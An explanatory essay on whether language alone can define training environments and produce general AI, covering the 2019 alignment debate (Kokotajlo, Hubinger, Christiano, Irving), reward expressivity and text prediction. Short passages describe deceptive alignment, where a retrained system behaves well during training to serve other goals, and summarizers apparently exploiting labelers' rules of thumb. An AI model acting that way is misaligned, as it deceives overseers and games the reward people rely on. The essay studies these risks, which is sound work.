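# Can Language Fully Define Training Environments for General AI?

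## The claim and where it came from

The language-sufficiency claim is the hypothesis that training on language alone can produce a machine with general intelligence, at a competitive cost, for the tasks that matter. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, stated it explicitly in 2019 because two well-known methods for supervising advanced AI seemed to depend on it. In debate, two models argue before a judge, who decides which was more truthful and useful. In amplification, a model learns to imitate, or win the approval of, a person who uses copies of that model as assistants. In both methods, people set tasks and judge answers in words. If language is a poor basis for training, a developer who relies on these methods will end up with a weaker system than rivals who don't.

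General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do the whole range of intellectual work a person can, including work the system wasn't prepared for. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays, because it can't draft a letter or plan a holiday. A hypothetical machine with general intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. In pretraining, developers run huge quantities of text through the model and have it predict each word from the words before it. Suppose the text reads "The kettle boiled, so she made the tea", and the model gave "tea" a probability of one quarter. Its penalty, or loss, at that word is −ln(0.25), about 1.39. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction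 lowers the loss; once "tea" has a probability of one half, the loss there is down to 0.69. Over a whole text the loss is the sum

L(θ) = − Σₜ ln P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and wₜ for the word at position t. Making this sum small is the same thing as making the text probable, and nobody has to label anything by hand.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. For a maze, a designer might give a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. There is no such formula for a good summary of a news article, so in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people compare samples of a model's output and used their answers to build a model of the reward. With 5,000 comparisons, the language model did well at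 continuing text in a cheerful or physically descriptive style. With 60,000, the resulting summarizers copied whole sentences from the article but skipped irrelevant preamble. The human labelers rated these summaries very highly, though the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb the labelers relied on.

The two kinds of training now usually come in sequence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposes a simpler substitute for the reinforcement stage, describes the standard recipe. Pretraining on text gives the language model broad knowledge and some reasoning skill but leaves its behaviour hard to control. A reward model is then fitted to people's preferences. Finally, the language model is trained to increase the reward predicted by the reward model, without changing too much from its state before this stage.

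A training environment is everything that determines what a system sees, what it can do, what happens next and what score it gets during training. In the maze, that includes the walls. In pretraining, the environment consists of a body of text and the loss described above. The 2019 dispute was about whether such a simple environment could be enough.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

The claim was a response to an objection that Kokotajlo (2019) raised in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. "Prosaic" alignment supposes that methods like today's might be enough to build human-level AI within about two decades. Its researchers try to adapt those methods to build AI that is safe and as capable, or almost as capable, as the best system of its day. Debate and amplification are part of this programme. Kokotajlo assumed that these researchers had already thought of his objection, and he posted it to find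 out how they would respond.

He began by conjecturing that the best AI will come from the best algorithms, working towards the best objectives in the best environments, and that a project that does without any one of these will do much worse. He imagined, for example, that the best known route to general intelligence was to evolve a population of giant neural networks in a large and varied collection of video games. The systems reach the level of a dog one year, a chimpanzee two years later, and a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. He then imagined a team in that world whose safety method calls for debates.

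The team could train a system from scratch to win debates before human judges. If the conjecture holds, that system may never learn to argue about complex topics, and where it does, it will be worse at getting to the truth than a system first trained on the games. Alternatively, the team could take a system already trained on the games and retrain it to debate. That system is already competent, but it has probably acquired objectives very different from what its makers want, and the retraining has to change them. Kokotajlo called this a recipe for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other goal. He concluded that to keep a safety scheme competitive, developers would have to create misaligned systems on purpose and then hope to repair them. The only other option was to accept a weaker system and lobby successfully against the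 stronger ones, which he also thought hard.

Much of the claim depends on what "competitive" means. A method is competitive if its cost and ability are close enough to those of the best alternative that developers could afford to use it. Kokotajlo distinguished two ways a safe system could fall short. It might be ready as early as its unsafe rival but cost far more, or it might cost the same but arrive later, after a dangerous period when people could build powerful systems but not safe ones. He worried more about the delay than the cost.

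His dilemma has one way out, because training from scratch inside the safety scheme carries a penalty only if the scheme's environment is worse than the best one available. If language turns out to be among the best environments, much of that penalty disappears.

### The bet, and Christiano's doubt

Hubinger replied in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He granted that the concern was real and described debate and amplification as a bet that "language modeling alone is sufficient" to get everything one needs in a competitive way. He thought that the people making this bet should admit to it more often, but that it would probably succeed. He argued that language contains enough structure to yield all the high-level thinking anyone could want, and that developers will not miss the abilities it can't yield, such as fine-grained physical control. He added that if the main purpose of the first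 highly advanced system is to help build the second, language only has to produce a system that is good at that.

One reader asked what level of language modelling Hubinger had in mind, and whether passing a demanding text-based Turing test would count. Another understood how an agent could help build its successor, since it could be given the entire job, but didn't see how a text predictor could help. Hubinger answered that the goal of debate and amplification is an oracle, a system that answers arbitrary questions, including "how should we build the next AI?" He claimed only that language is a rich enough environment to train the first such oracle competitively.

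Paul Christiano, who had devised amplification, disagreed on two points. First, he doubted that language modelling would be competitive if it meant maximizing the probability of naturally occurring text or of human demonstrations, which is the pretraining loss given above. His doubt was about imitation as an objective, and he said he had no strong view on whether the data should be text alone or image inputs and motor-command outputs. Second, he denied that the safety methods needed the bet. If developers can train a language model on extra objectives alongside the main one, they can presumably do the same with another kind of model, and he asked what was so bad about using non-language data.

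Hubinger conceded part of this. He still hoped that active learning, in which the training procedure selects the most useful examples, might be enough without a full reinforcement-learning objective. He also gave a safety reason for staying with imitation, which was that we know what zero loss would mean. In imitative amplification, a system with zero loss is equivalent to an idealised tree of people who consult one another, and people can at least reason about whether such a tree is trustworthy. He added that embedding images in the language data would not weaken this argument. Allowing images widened "language" well beyond plain text, and he kept the wider sense in his later statements of the claim.

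Christiano's own plan was to train an agent and a question-answerer jointly, improving both with every update, so that the answerer would know everything the agent knows. He thought it would be a mistake to add the answerer at the end, because it could not then use the regularities that the main training had uncovered. Its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's actions, and it could not provide a good reward or a reliable warning. The discussion's test case was whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, would have become as strong if it had also had to learn to answer questions. The defence of joint training was that a policy that both plays and answers should need to be only slightly larger than one that plays, because it has to report only what it already knows. This was "reasonably likely", and a key premise of the project. Finding that policy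 would probably take only slightly more training. Christiano's plan therefore avoids the bet on language but assumes instead that a system which learned its skills elsewhere can put what it knows into words with only slightly more capacity and training.

Kokotajlo's conjecture poses a difficulty even if language is the right medium. To match the best text predictors, a team would need to train on something like the whole internet, since a collection of debate transcripts would be too narrow, and a system that had learned to predict the whole internet might not be safe to retrain for a new task. Hubinger's bet therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma by itself. Learning to predict text must also not produce a goal-directed agent, a hope that another commenter, John Maxwell, pressed. Kokotajlo was sceptical but amended his post to say that the dilemma would not really arise in that case. In a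 later update he wrote that the hope seemed "true enough in practice". He thought pretrained models were probably not agents and that some doubt had been warranted, though less than he had felt. That update concerns whether pretrained models are safe to retrain. It doesn't address whether text is enough to make them generally intelligent or what reinforcement learning may add later.

### Hubinger's later statements

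Hubinger made the best-known version of the claim in January 2020. He saw a strong case that language is a rich enough dataset for training an AGI, at least for the sorts of task that people will want from their first one. His main example was improving the design of the next AGI. He later added a note that "language" included embedded images and video. He thought that imitating people's language would probably not produce fine motor control, but that the first AGI was unlikely to need it to compete. He also pointed out that imitative amplification is a language-modelling problem, so general improvements in language models should improve it too.

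By May, Hubinger had split competitiveness into two parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) asks of each proposal whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead (training competitiveness), and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do (performance competitiveness). On training competitiveness, he judged it likely that imitating human language, including images and video, combined with techniques for learning from fewer examples, would be competitive at "highly-cognitive tasks such as general-purpose decision-making" but not at fine motor control. He concluded that the approach could compete as long as the main economic uses of AGI are highly cognitive.

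That condition differs from the one he gave in the comments and in January. A system might be very good at designing its successor and still lose the market to machines that can weld or stack shelves. An economy might also want mostly desk work while the crucial step in AI research requires something that language doesn't teach. The argument from the successor is less demanding, because physical skill can wait until the second system. But it assumes that developers will have time to build the systems in that order, and Kokotajlo's worry about dates bears on that assumption.

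Hubinger left open whether powerful AI requires reinforcement learning. If it does, he wrote, it doesn't matter that language modelling is easier. The answer depends on whether developers must train agents explicitly, and even then a model might pick up agency by imitating people, who already have it. Two of his eleven proposals allow for both possibilities by combining amplification with a reinforcement-learning environment. In one, the added reward gives a richer training signal and helps with long tasks, where it is hard to tell which step deserves the credit, but this requires running the environment. The other resembles Christiano's pair. It trains an agent together with a question-answerer that learns to explain the agent to a human, then discards the agent and keeps the answerer.

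Hubinger sounded less sure in a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*. He said that nobody really knew how competitive the training for imitative amplification would be, though the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models at the time, was a reason for optimism. He also said that debate would only ever solve "language problems", and asked whether answering questions would be enough in what could be a very competitive marketplace.

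### What Irving said

Hubinger credited much of his thinking on this to Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the paper that proposed debate and a co-author of the study of summaries and styles by Ziegler and colleagues. But the view Irving was willing to state publicly, in two long interviews, was different.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (March 2019), Irving called natural language the most important domain for debate, because people use it to discuss abstract and subtle moral concepts, and debate is meant to be a task that covers all of human reasoning. His team's machine experiments had used images until then only because images were easier. He also said that he would not want to start by using AGI for "fast twitch" tasks such as driving. He preferred slower, deliberative tasks, where people can take a minute to question the system. This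 resembles Hubinger's exception for motor control, but Irving was discussing where to deploy a system, while Hubinger was discussing what training on language can teach it.

Irving did come close to the claim in places. He said the task of debating might be so rich that a system would learn a great deal about the world and about how to think, which he saw as a danger because the system might end up with separate goals. He also suggested that debaters could be asked for a better method of alignment, or could generate the data for a small network that drives a car. Both ideas partly resemble Hubinger's argument about successors. But Irving had feared that amplification would waste so much effort on breaking questions into parts that it couldn't keep up with unsafe methods. Debate had a different weakness, which was handling knowledge based on statistical intuition, such as someone's feeling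 that it will rain tomorrow after seeing a lot of past weather. Without a way to include that knowledge, he said, debate might not be competitive with other forms of machine learning.

In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving, by then at DeepMind, gave two reasons for working on language models. The first was that people communicate what they want in language, so a system meant to do what they want should ask them and talk through the subtleties. The second was that alignment will need language whatever the target domain, so a researcher always has to deal with "language plus X", and choosing language as the X leaves fewer things to deal with. He expected to use the same machinery later for models that also handle images. The second reason is about simplifying research and would hold even if text alone could never produce general intelligence. Neither interview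 contains the claim that language is a sufficient training environment, though Irving may have made it to Hubinger privately.

### The argument in four premises

None of these people set out the whole argument from language to safety. Put together from what they did say, it runs as follows.

1. The tasks that matter can be expressed in language.
2. Training on tasks expressed in language produces general ability, competitively.
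3. What the designers write fixes what the training rewards and what the system learns.
4. People can judge the results in language.

The conclusion is that people can use language to specify what they want from advanced AI and to oversee it, and that this can support safety.

Hubinger's bet covers the first two premises, and most of its risk lies in the second. "Prove this theorem" and "fold this shirt" each state a task clearly, but they don't teach anyone how to do it. Irving's case for language rests mainly on the first and fourth premises. He acknowledged problems with the fourth, since human judges have biases and an answer can look excellent but contain a flaw that nobody notices until someone points it out.

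The third premise combines two conditions, and one can hold without the other. Alignment researchers use "outer alignment" to mean that the reward matches what the designers intended, and "inner alignment" to mean that the model's own objective matches the reward. The summarizers that copied sentences may be a small failure of outer alignment, since the researchers wanted good summaries but the reward tracked what labelers happened to like. Hubinger used a maze to illustrate a failure of inner alignment. A model that reaches the end of every training maze appears to be trying to reach the end, but it may be pursuing something else that coincided with the end in those mazes, and a new maze could separate the two.

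The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If only the second is false, developers could still follow Christiano's plan, which is to get the ability from some other environment and train the system to answer questions about what it knows. Using language to make systems safe would then take more resources but might still be feasible. The outcome is worse if the second is true and the third or fourth is false, because training on language would then produce very capable systems whose goals nobody had managed to set in words, or whose answers nobody could check.

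## What it means for language to define an environment

The argument's first premise, that people can express the tasks that matter in language, seems plausible. "Make a cup of tea", for example, is easy to understand. To learn this task, a system also needs a kitchen or a simulation of one, a way to act in it, and a signal that depends on whether the tea got made. For language to define the whole training environment, someone has to specify all of these in language too.

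### The parts of an environment

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a standard way of writing an environment down. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the version for a learner that may not see everything, which is a list of seven items:

⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition rule T takes a state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. The observation function I gives what the learner sees in each state, and O is the set of things it might see. R assigns a reward to each state (in other versions, to each state and action). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a whole run is worth

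r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for a policy that makes this total large. Researchers call such an environment "Markov" because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there.

In tic-tac-toe, a state is a position on the board, the learner sees all of it, and an action puts a mark in an empty square. The transition rule adds the learner's mark and then the opponent's reply, so the opponent is part of the environment. The reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Pretraining on text fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, and the action is the set of probabilities the model gives for the next word. It is an unusual case because the model's actions never change what happens next. The next word comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted.

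A developer who wants general ability needs many environments, and therefore also a distribution, which sets how often the learner meets each one.

Language can be the medium of an environment, so that the learner reads and writes text. Someone can also use language to describe an environment, whatever the learner sees and does in it. A debate uses language in both ways, while making tea with a robot arm needs it only for the description.

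| Part | A debate in text | Making tea |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner sees | The question and the other side's arguments | Camera images, or a written account of them |
| What it can do | Write an argument | Move its joints, or name a step such as "fill the kettle" |
| What happens next | The opponent replies | Water heats, cups break |
| The task | "Convince the judge" | "Make a cup of tea" |
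| The score | The judge's verdict | A test of what is in the cup, or someone's opinion of it |

Language supplies everything in the middle column except the opponent's and the judge's minds. In the right-hand column, it supplies the task easily and the interface with some loss. The "what happens next" row is hard to supply in language because the transition rule for water and china is physics. Hubinger's bet was mostly about language as a medium, since he asked what a system could learn from text. The first premise is about language as a description, and a developer might get either without the other.

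### Three senses of "fully define"

In the weakest sense, language defines an environment if someone can write the environment as a string of symbols. Every file on a computer is such a string, so any environment a computer can run, from tic-tac-toe to a flight simulator, meets this standard. The standard is nearly trivial because it includes environments that nobody has described or could describe in a sentence. If "language" means any string, the claim that language can define every training environment means only that computers can run them.

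In a more demanding sense, language defines an environment only if exactly one environment fits the description, so that two competent readers would build the same thing. Ordinary task descriptions rarely meet this standard. Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, points out that researchers usually specify a language task informally, with a word such as "translation" whose meaning they take from outside the definition. They often add a dataset of examples, which makes the task clearer but doesn't fully define it. If every picture in an image-description dataset shows a giraffe, the examples fit both the task of describing images and the narrower task of describing giraffes.

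A description can also be exact but too long for anyone to write. Theorists measure the complexity of an environment by the length of the shortest program that fully describes it. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, start from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that uses this length as a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

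Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The formula assumes that every computable environment has an encoding, but it doesn't provide a way to find a short one, since no procedure can calculate K in general. Schaul and colleagues therefore replace K with the length of whatever description is available plus the logarithm of the environment's running time, which can be measured.

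The safety argument requires more than the ability to encode an environment in language. Debate and amplification require people who can write the task and follow what happens, so the description must be short enough to write and clear enough to specify what matters.

### Words, code and game description languages

Tic-tac-toe shows how much the length of a description depends on who or what will read it. Most people could play from this 21-word description: "Two players take turns marking empty squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins." But it leaves open whether diagonals count, who starts, what a full board is worth, what happens if a player picks an occupied square, and how good the opponent is. People fill these gaps from their knowledge of similar games, usually without noticing, but a programmer has to settle each one before the game will run.

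Game description languages sit between English and general-purpose code. Each consists of a notation and an interpreter, a program that turns any valid string in the notation into a playable game. Schaul and colleagues report that the example definition of tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language that Stanford's general game-playing competition uses, and six lines in another language, Ludi. The Stanford language builds a game from basic objects, actions and relations, and could in principle define a very large number of games. Ludi has ready-made components for features such as the board's shape, but covers only a subset of board games. A still narrower language, made for games like Pac-Man, uses strings of fixed length in which each position has a set meaning, such as the number of things of a given colour.

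A short description is often short because the interpreter already contains most of the game. Schaul and colleagues note that an interpreter could include a complete commercial game engine and its artwork. A few lines could then specify a three-dimensional shooting game, but nearly all of the physics would be in the engine. English works in much the same way, with the reader's knowledge of the world as the interpreter. Whether words define an environment therefore depends on which interpreter one allows, and the information in that interpreter has to come from somewhere.

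Any general-purpose programming language could also serve as a game description language, but most programs lack the fixed channels for input, output and reward that a game needs. If these channels are assigned arbitrarily, for example to particular parts of memory, almost no valid program is a meaningful game. A language can therefore express every environment and still leave the useful ones hard to find.

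In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposes that algorithms should generate their own training environments. He calls an encoding of environments "Darwin Complete" if it can create any possible learning environment, by analogy with "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation. An earlier system from his team did not meet this standard. It described each environment by a list of numbers, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the stumps in an obstacle course, so it could never produce a door, a swimming world or a game of chess, however long it ran.

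Clune's own candidate was a neural network that generates data or whole worlds for a second network to learn from. In an early test, his team trained a generator to produce examples for teaching a student network to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned four times faster than it did from real digits, although the generated images looked nothing like digits to a person. An encoding can thus be extremely expressive and useful for training without being readable by anyone, but such an encoding would be little help to methods that rely on people to supervise in words. Clune also warned that the space of worlds such a network could generate might be too large to search, and suggested restricting it to worlds that run in a physics simulator based on our own physical laws.

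Code is a more readable candidate. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to propose a task in a line of English and another to write the environment in Python. The code must contain four functions, which set up the starting state, update the world after each action, compute the reward, and determine when the episode ends. Python is Turing complete, so the method could in principle produce any computable environment, but in these experiments the code can only build worlds inside PyBullet, an existing physics simulator.

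The task description "cross a bridge with moving segments" specifies little of the environment. The code has to specify where each segment starts and how it moves, reward progress, and end the run if the robot falls. The simulator handles gravity and collisions. The task and the world can also vary separately. "Kick the ball into the moving target" and "steer the ball around the moving target" can share one simulated world and differ only in the reward function.

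### Is every scored interaction a language game?

Schaul (2024) makes a stronger claim for language in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He borrows the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and defines it as a set of rules, "expressible in code", for how one or more players interact. Each player's inputs and outputs are language, and each receives a numerical score at the end. Debate and negotiation both fit this definition. Schaul argues, "almost tautologically", that any process that generates data through interaction and has tractable feedback is a language game.

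In *OMNI-EPIC*, a robot's task begins as an English sentence, but the robot doesn't receive or produce language. It sees 64-by-64-pixel images and the positions and velocities of its joints, and it chooses among six actions, such as turning, jumping and going forward. It generates data by interacting with its surroundings, and a function scores it.

Converting everything to text would make the claim true, but only in the encoding sense, in which it is true of anything a computer can process. The actions are easy to convert, since "jump" is already a word. Each image becomes a list of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each). Nobody would understand the picture from that list, which counts as language only because it is a string.

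Schaul has a better argument for counting code and mathematics as language. People developed formal notation and programming languages inside natural language, and could in principle work through them in natural language, much as someone does mental arithmetic. On this view, an interpreter makes code faster to run but doesn't make it a different kind of thing. That seems right for a proof or a short program, because someone can explain each symbol in English and a patient reader can follow the steps. It doesn't extend to camera images, because their individual numbers don't have meanings that a reader could combine in this way.

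Schaul is discussing learners that already read and write language and improve by feeding their outputs back to themselves. For them the claim follows from the definition, because if the players' inputs and outputs are language, any scored interaction between them is a language game. It doesn't follow that language would be enough for other kinds of learners. Schlangen defines a "language task" more loosely, requiring natural language in only the input or the output. He counts following written directions through a building as a language task, although the output is movement.

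The language-sufficiency claim therefore has a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, "language" means only natural-language text. In the wide version, it also includes code, formal notation, and images or video embedded in text, which is close to how Hubinger came to use it. If a model became capable by training on text, code and pictures together, that supports the wide claim but doesn't settle the narrow one. Evidence that plain text lacks something would count against the narrow claim, though the wide one may still be true.

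### A kitchen with twenty open questions

Even a careful description usually fits many environments. Imagine a paragraph about a kitchen that leaves 20 yes-or-no details open, such as whether the kettle works, whether the stove is gas and whether the top drawer locks. If any combination is possible, the number of kitchens that fit the paragraph is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

A developer who simulates a thousand of the environments that fit the description has covered less than a tenth of one per cent of them. Each short sentence that settles another open question halves the number of possible environments, so 20 more would reduce it to one. This works only because the example assumes that nothing else is open. In a real kitchen, the temperature of the water and the friction of the floor can take any value in a continuous range. Schlangen contrasts chess and Go, which a simulator can model completely,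 with the interior of a house as experienced by someone moving through it. He says the house can be modelled only approximately, partly because the person's own body is part of the environment.

Many of the open details won't matter. If only five of the 20 affect whether the learner can make tea, the million kitchens fall into 32 groups, and the 32,768 kitchens within each group are interchangeable for that purpose. A description needs to settle only the details that affect the task, but someone has to know which details those are, and they will differ from task to task.

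Designers may also leave details open deliberately, because a learner that has practised in only one kitchen may fail in another. Dennis and colleagues define an "underspecified" environment by adding an eighth item to the list, a set Θ of free parameters. In the example, Θ contains the 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and choosing one gives a fully specified kitchen. The parameters can also change from step to step, so a drawer might jam halfway through a run. *PACE* (2026) still uses this formulation and calls each fully specified version a "level". There may be far too many levels to train on, so the method has to select informative ones.

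How the unspecified details are chosen can matter as much as the description. Dennis and colleagues studied mazes whose block positions were left unspecified. Placing blocks at random rarely produces anything like a wall, so the learner gets little practice with real mazes. An adversary trained to make the learner fail may put the goal where nobody can reach it. Their method trains a second learner alongside the first and rewards the adversary for the gap between their scores. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners fail, so it must produce mazes that one learner can solve and the other can't yet. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained by the other two methods. All three methods start from the same underspecified maze, but they amount to different training environments because the distribution of mazes helps determine what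 the learner sees.

### A task that a sentence can state and a reward cannot

The problems so far come from descriptions that leave too much unspecified, but even a perfectly clear description can be impossible to translate into the required format. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task the designer has in mind from the problem of conveying it to a learner that responds only to reward. They allow a task to be a set of acceptable policies, and ask whether some reward function makes all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse.

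For example, a learner might alternate between two rooms, left and right, each with a red and a blue button. It starts in the left room and presses one button per visit, and either button moves it to the other room. The task is "choose the same colour in both rooms". If the learner always presses the same button in a given room, it has four possible policies. With the left room's choice first, these are RR, RB, BR and BB, and only RR and BB are acceptable.

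Suppose the reward depends only on the current room and button. The designer then has four numbers to choose, x_R and x_B for the buttons in the left room and y_R and y_B for those in the right. With c = 1/(1 − γ²), the policies are worth

V(RR) = c(x_R + γy_R)
V(BB) = c(x_B + γy_B)
V(RB) = c(x_R + γy_B)
V(BR) = c(x_B + γy_R)

Add the first two lines, then the last two. Each sum contains the same four numbers, so

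V(RR) + V(BB) = V(RB) + V(BR)

Suppose that RR and BB are both optimal, with value M, so the left side is 2M. Neither RB nor BR can be worth more than M, so to add up to 2M both must be worth exactly M, which makes them optimal too. No choice of the four numbers therefore makes the two acceptable policies the only optimal ones. The same equation rules out a weaker requirement, that RR and BB each be worth more than both RB and BR, even if RR and BB are not worth the same.

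Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the learner must choose each action in exactly one state. They report that no Markov reward can express it, whatever the transition rule or discount factor. The general reason is that a Markov reward determines the best actions in each state separately. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward only if it contains every policy that can be formed from a list of permitted actions for each state. To permit both RR and BB, each room's list must contain red and blue, which also permits RB and BR. The task "always go in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason.

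Such cases also occur among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues generated tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may be particular to their environments. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The algorithm requires a complete specification of the environment, so it can't be applied to a kitchen whose details are left open. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who has left 20 details open may therefore be unable to write one reward function that works in every possible kitchen,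 even if the instruction is the same in each.

Adding memory to the state fixes the two-room problem. The environment records the first colour the learner pressed and shows it to the learner, so the left room with no record is now a different state from the left room with "red" recorded. The first press earns no reward, and each later press earns 1 if it matches the recorded colour and 0 otherwise. Repeating the first colour for ever earns γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 if γ is 0.9. A learner that presses red on the left and blue on the right matches the record only on every second press, and earns about 4.3. Any departure from the first colour lowers the total, so the best behaviour is all red or all blue, as the sentence specified. The reward still depends only on the present state and action, but the state now includes the first colour pressed.

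Researchers have developed systematic ways to make this repair. An early method, *Rewarding Behaviors*, lets the designer attach rewards to formulas about what has happened so far, and automatically adds whatever the state needs to track them. A later device, the reward machine, is a small chart of memory states with rules for moving between them. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a learner that must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market, where it finally receives a reward. The machine records the learner's progress, so ordinary learning algorithms still work. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns natural-language task descriptions into reward machines.

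According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a finite chart can handle any reward that depends on which of a finite set of patterns the history fits, but not one that requires counting without an upper bound how often the learner has visited a place. A text environment can avoid this limit by using the whole transcript so far as the state. The state then contains the past, so any reward based on the transcript is Markov, but the number of possible states is enormous. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside for a similar reason, since the number of histories grows so fast with their length that such rewards may not be a reasonable thing to learn from.

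Some instructions can't be fully captured by a reward, even one that remembers past moves. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" is clear English, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that no Markov reward makes it the only optimal policy. If mixing all three moves is optimal, then always playing rock is just as good. With memory, a designer could reward a learner for keeping the three totals equal, but a fixed cycle of rock, paper and scissors would earn the full reward without being random. To get random play, the designer would have to change something other than the reward, for instance by adding an opponent that learns to exploit any pattern.

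## Whether text carries enough of the world to learn to think

Stating a task in words doesn't teach anyone to do it, so the argument needs a second premise, that training on language produces general ability at a competitive cost. The simplest form of this training is predicting text, so the case for the premise starts with what good prediction requires.

### What it takes to predict the next word

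A language model might be trained to fill in the missing word in this passage: "Ann put the key in the blue box. Then she tipped everything from the blue box into the red one. To get the key back, she opened the ___ box." A model that relies on how often each colour appeared nearby might give "blue" a probability of two thirds and "red" one third. Since the correct word is "red", its loss is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. A model that tracks where the key is might give "red" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. Training therefore favours whatever inside the network tracks the key, even though nobody set out to teach the model about keys or boxes.

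The argument generalises from there. What people write depends on what happens in the world, and on what the writers know and want. A model that represents a chemical reaction will be better at predicting the results section of a chemistry paper. A model that represents a character's mistaken belief will be better at predicting what she does next. The average loss per word has two parts:

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

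Here p stands for the true probabilities of the next word given the text so far, and q for the model's. H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. A model with D at zero would give the right probabilities even when the next word depends on arithmetic, physics or someone's motives. Predicting human text this well therefore seems to require something like general intelligence.

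No real training run reaches that limit, and the remaining errors may be the ones that matter. If a word like "red" appears once in every thousand words, learning to track the key improves the average loss by only about 0.001, whereas grammar and spelling affect almost every word. The text may also be compatible with many different worlds, in which case matching it perfectly wouldn't show which one is real. And a network may learn a simpler way to predict the word than modelling what the text is about. Researchers have tested this last possibility the most.

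### Thinking without senses

If thought requires senses, no amount of text will produce a thinker, whatever the training loss. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume all held versions of the view that thought requires senses, at least for humans. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against extending this view to every possible mind. His case rests on a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery.

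The pure thinker might begin with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and later proving that there are infinitely many primes. We can apparently conceive of such a being without contradiction, and Chalmers takes this as evidence that it is possible unless someone finds a specific reason why not. He considers whether all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, and whether all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, body or actions. He finds each kind of dependence plausible for some thoughts but not for all. For example, the concept "red" may need sight, but "two" doesn't seem to. He grants that these quick arguments are far from conclusive.

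A pure thinker could have concepts from logic and mathematics, and could think about causes and itself. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing", and its idea of space would be a mathematical structure. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama by name, because nothing connects it to him.

Language changes that last limit. A being that receives sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" can start to use the name and think about the man, much as newspaper readers do with people they have never met. The reader is causally connected to Obama through the people who wrote about him. Chalmers thinks such a being would still only partly understand sensory concepts, bodily action and arguably space. He argues that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, but he doesn't claim that they do. This removes an obstacle to the language-sufficiency claim, but his exceptions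 overlap with the physical reasoning that many practical tasks need.

Rothschild (2024) makes a more positive case for language in *Language and Thought*, a chapter he lightly revised in May 2026. He starts from the observation that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects, such as physical causes, numbers and other people's aims, are those with extensive language training. For example, he asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and it answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. Programs that play Go or video games can become very strong, but they need far more practice at each new game than a person does.

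Rothschild's explanation is compression. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store. He estimates that a 15-second, low-quality video of the theft would take about 12,000,000 bits, 62,500 times as many. The video contains more information, but almost none of it matters to someone who wants to know whether the bicycle is still there. A system that learns from video must work out for itself which details matter, and it has far more possible continuations to choose between. Writers have already done much of this work for a system that learns from text, by picking out the objects, causes and motives.

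Rothschild also says he would be refuted if a system with no language training could continue videos in ways that require strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers, or if a program could learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. He acknowledges that newer systems trained to model the world, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, would call for discussion, but doesn't expect them to change the basic argument.

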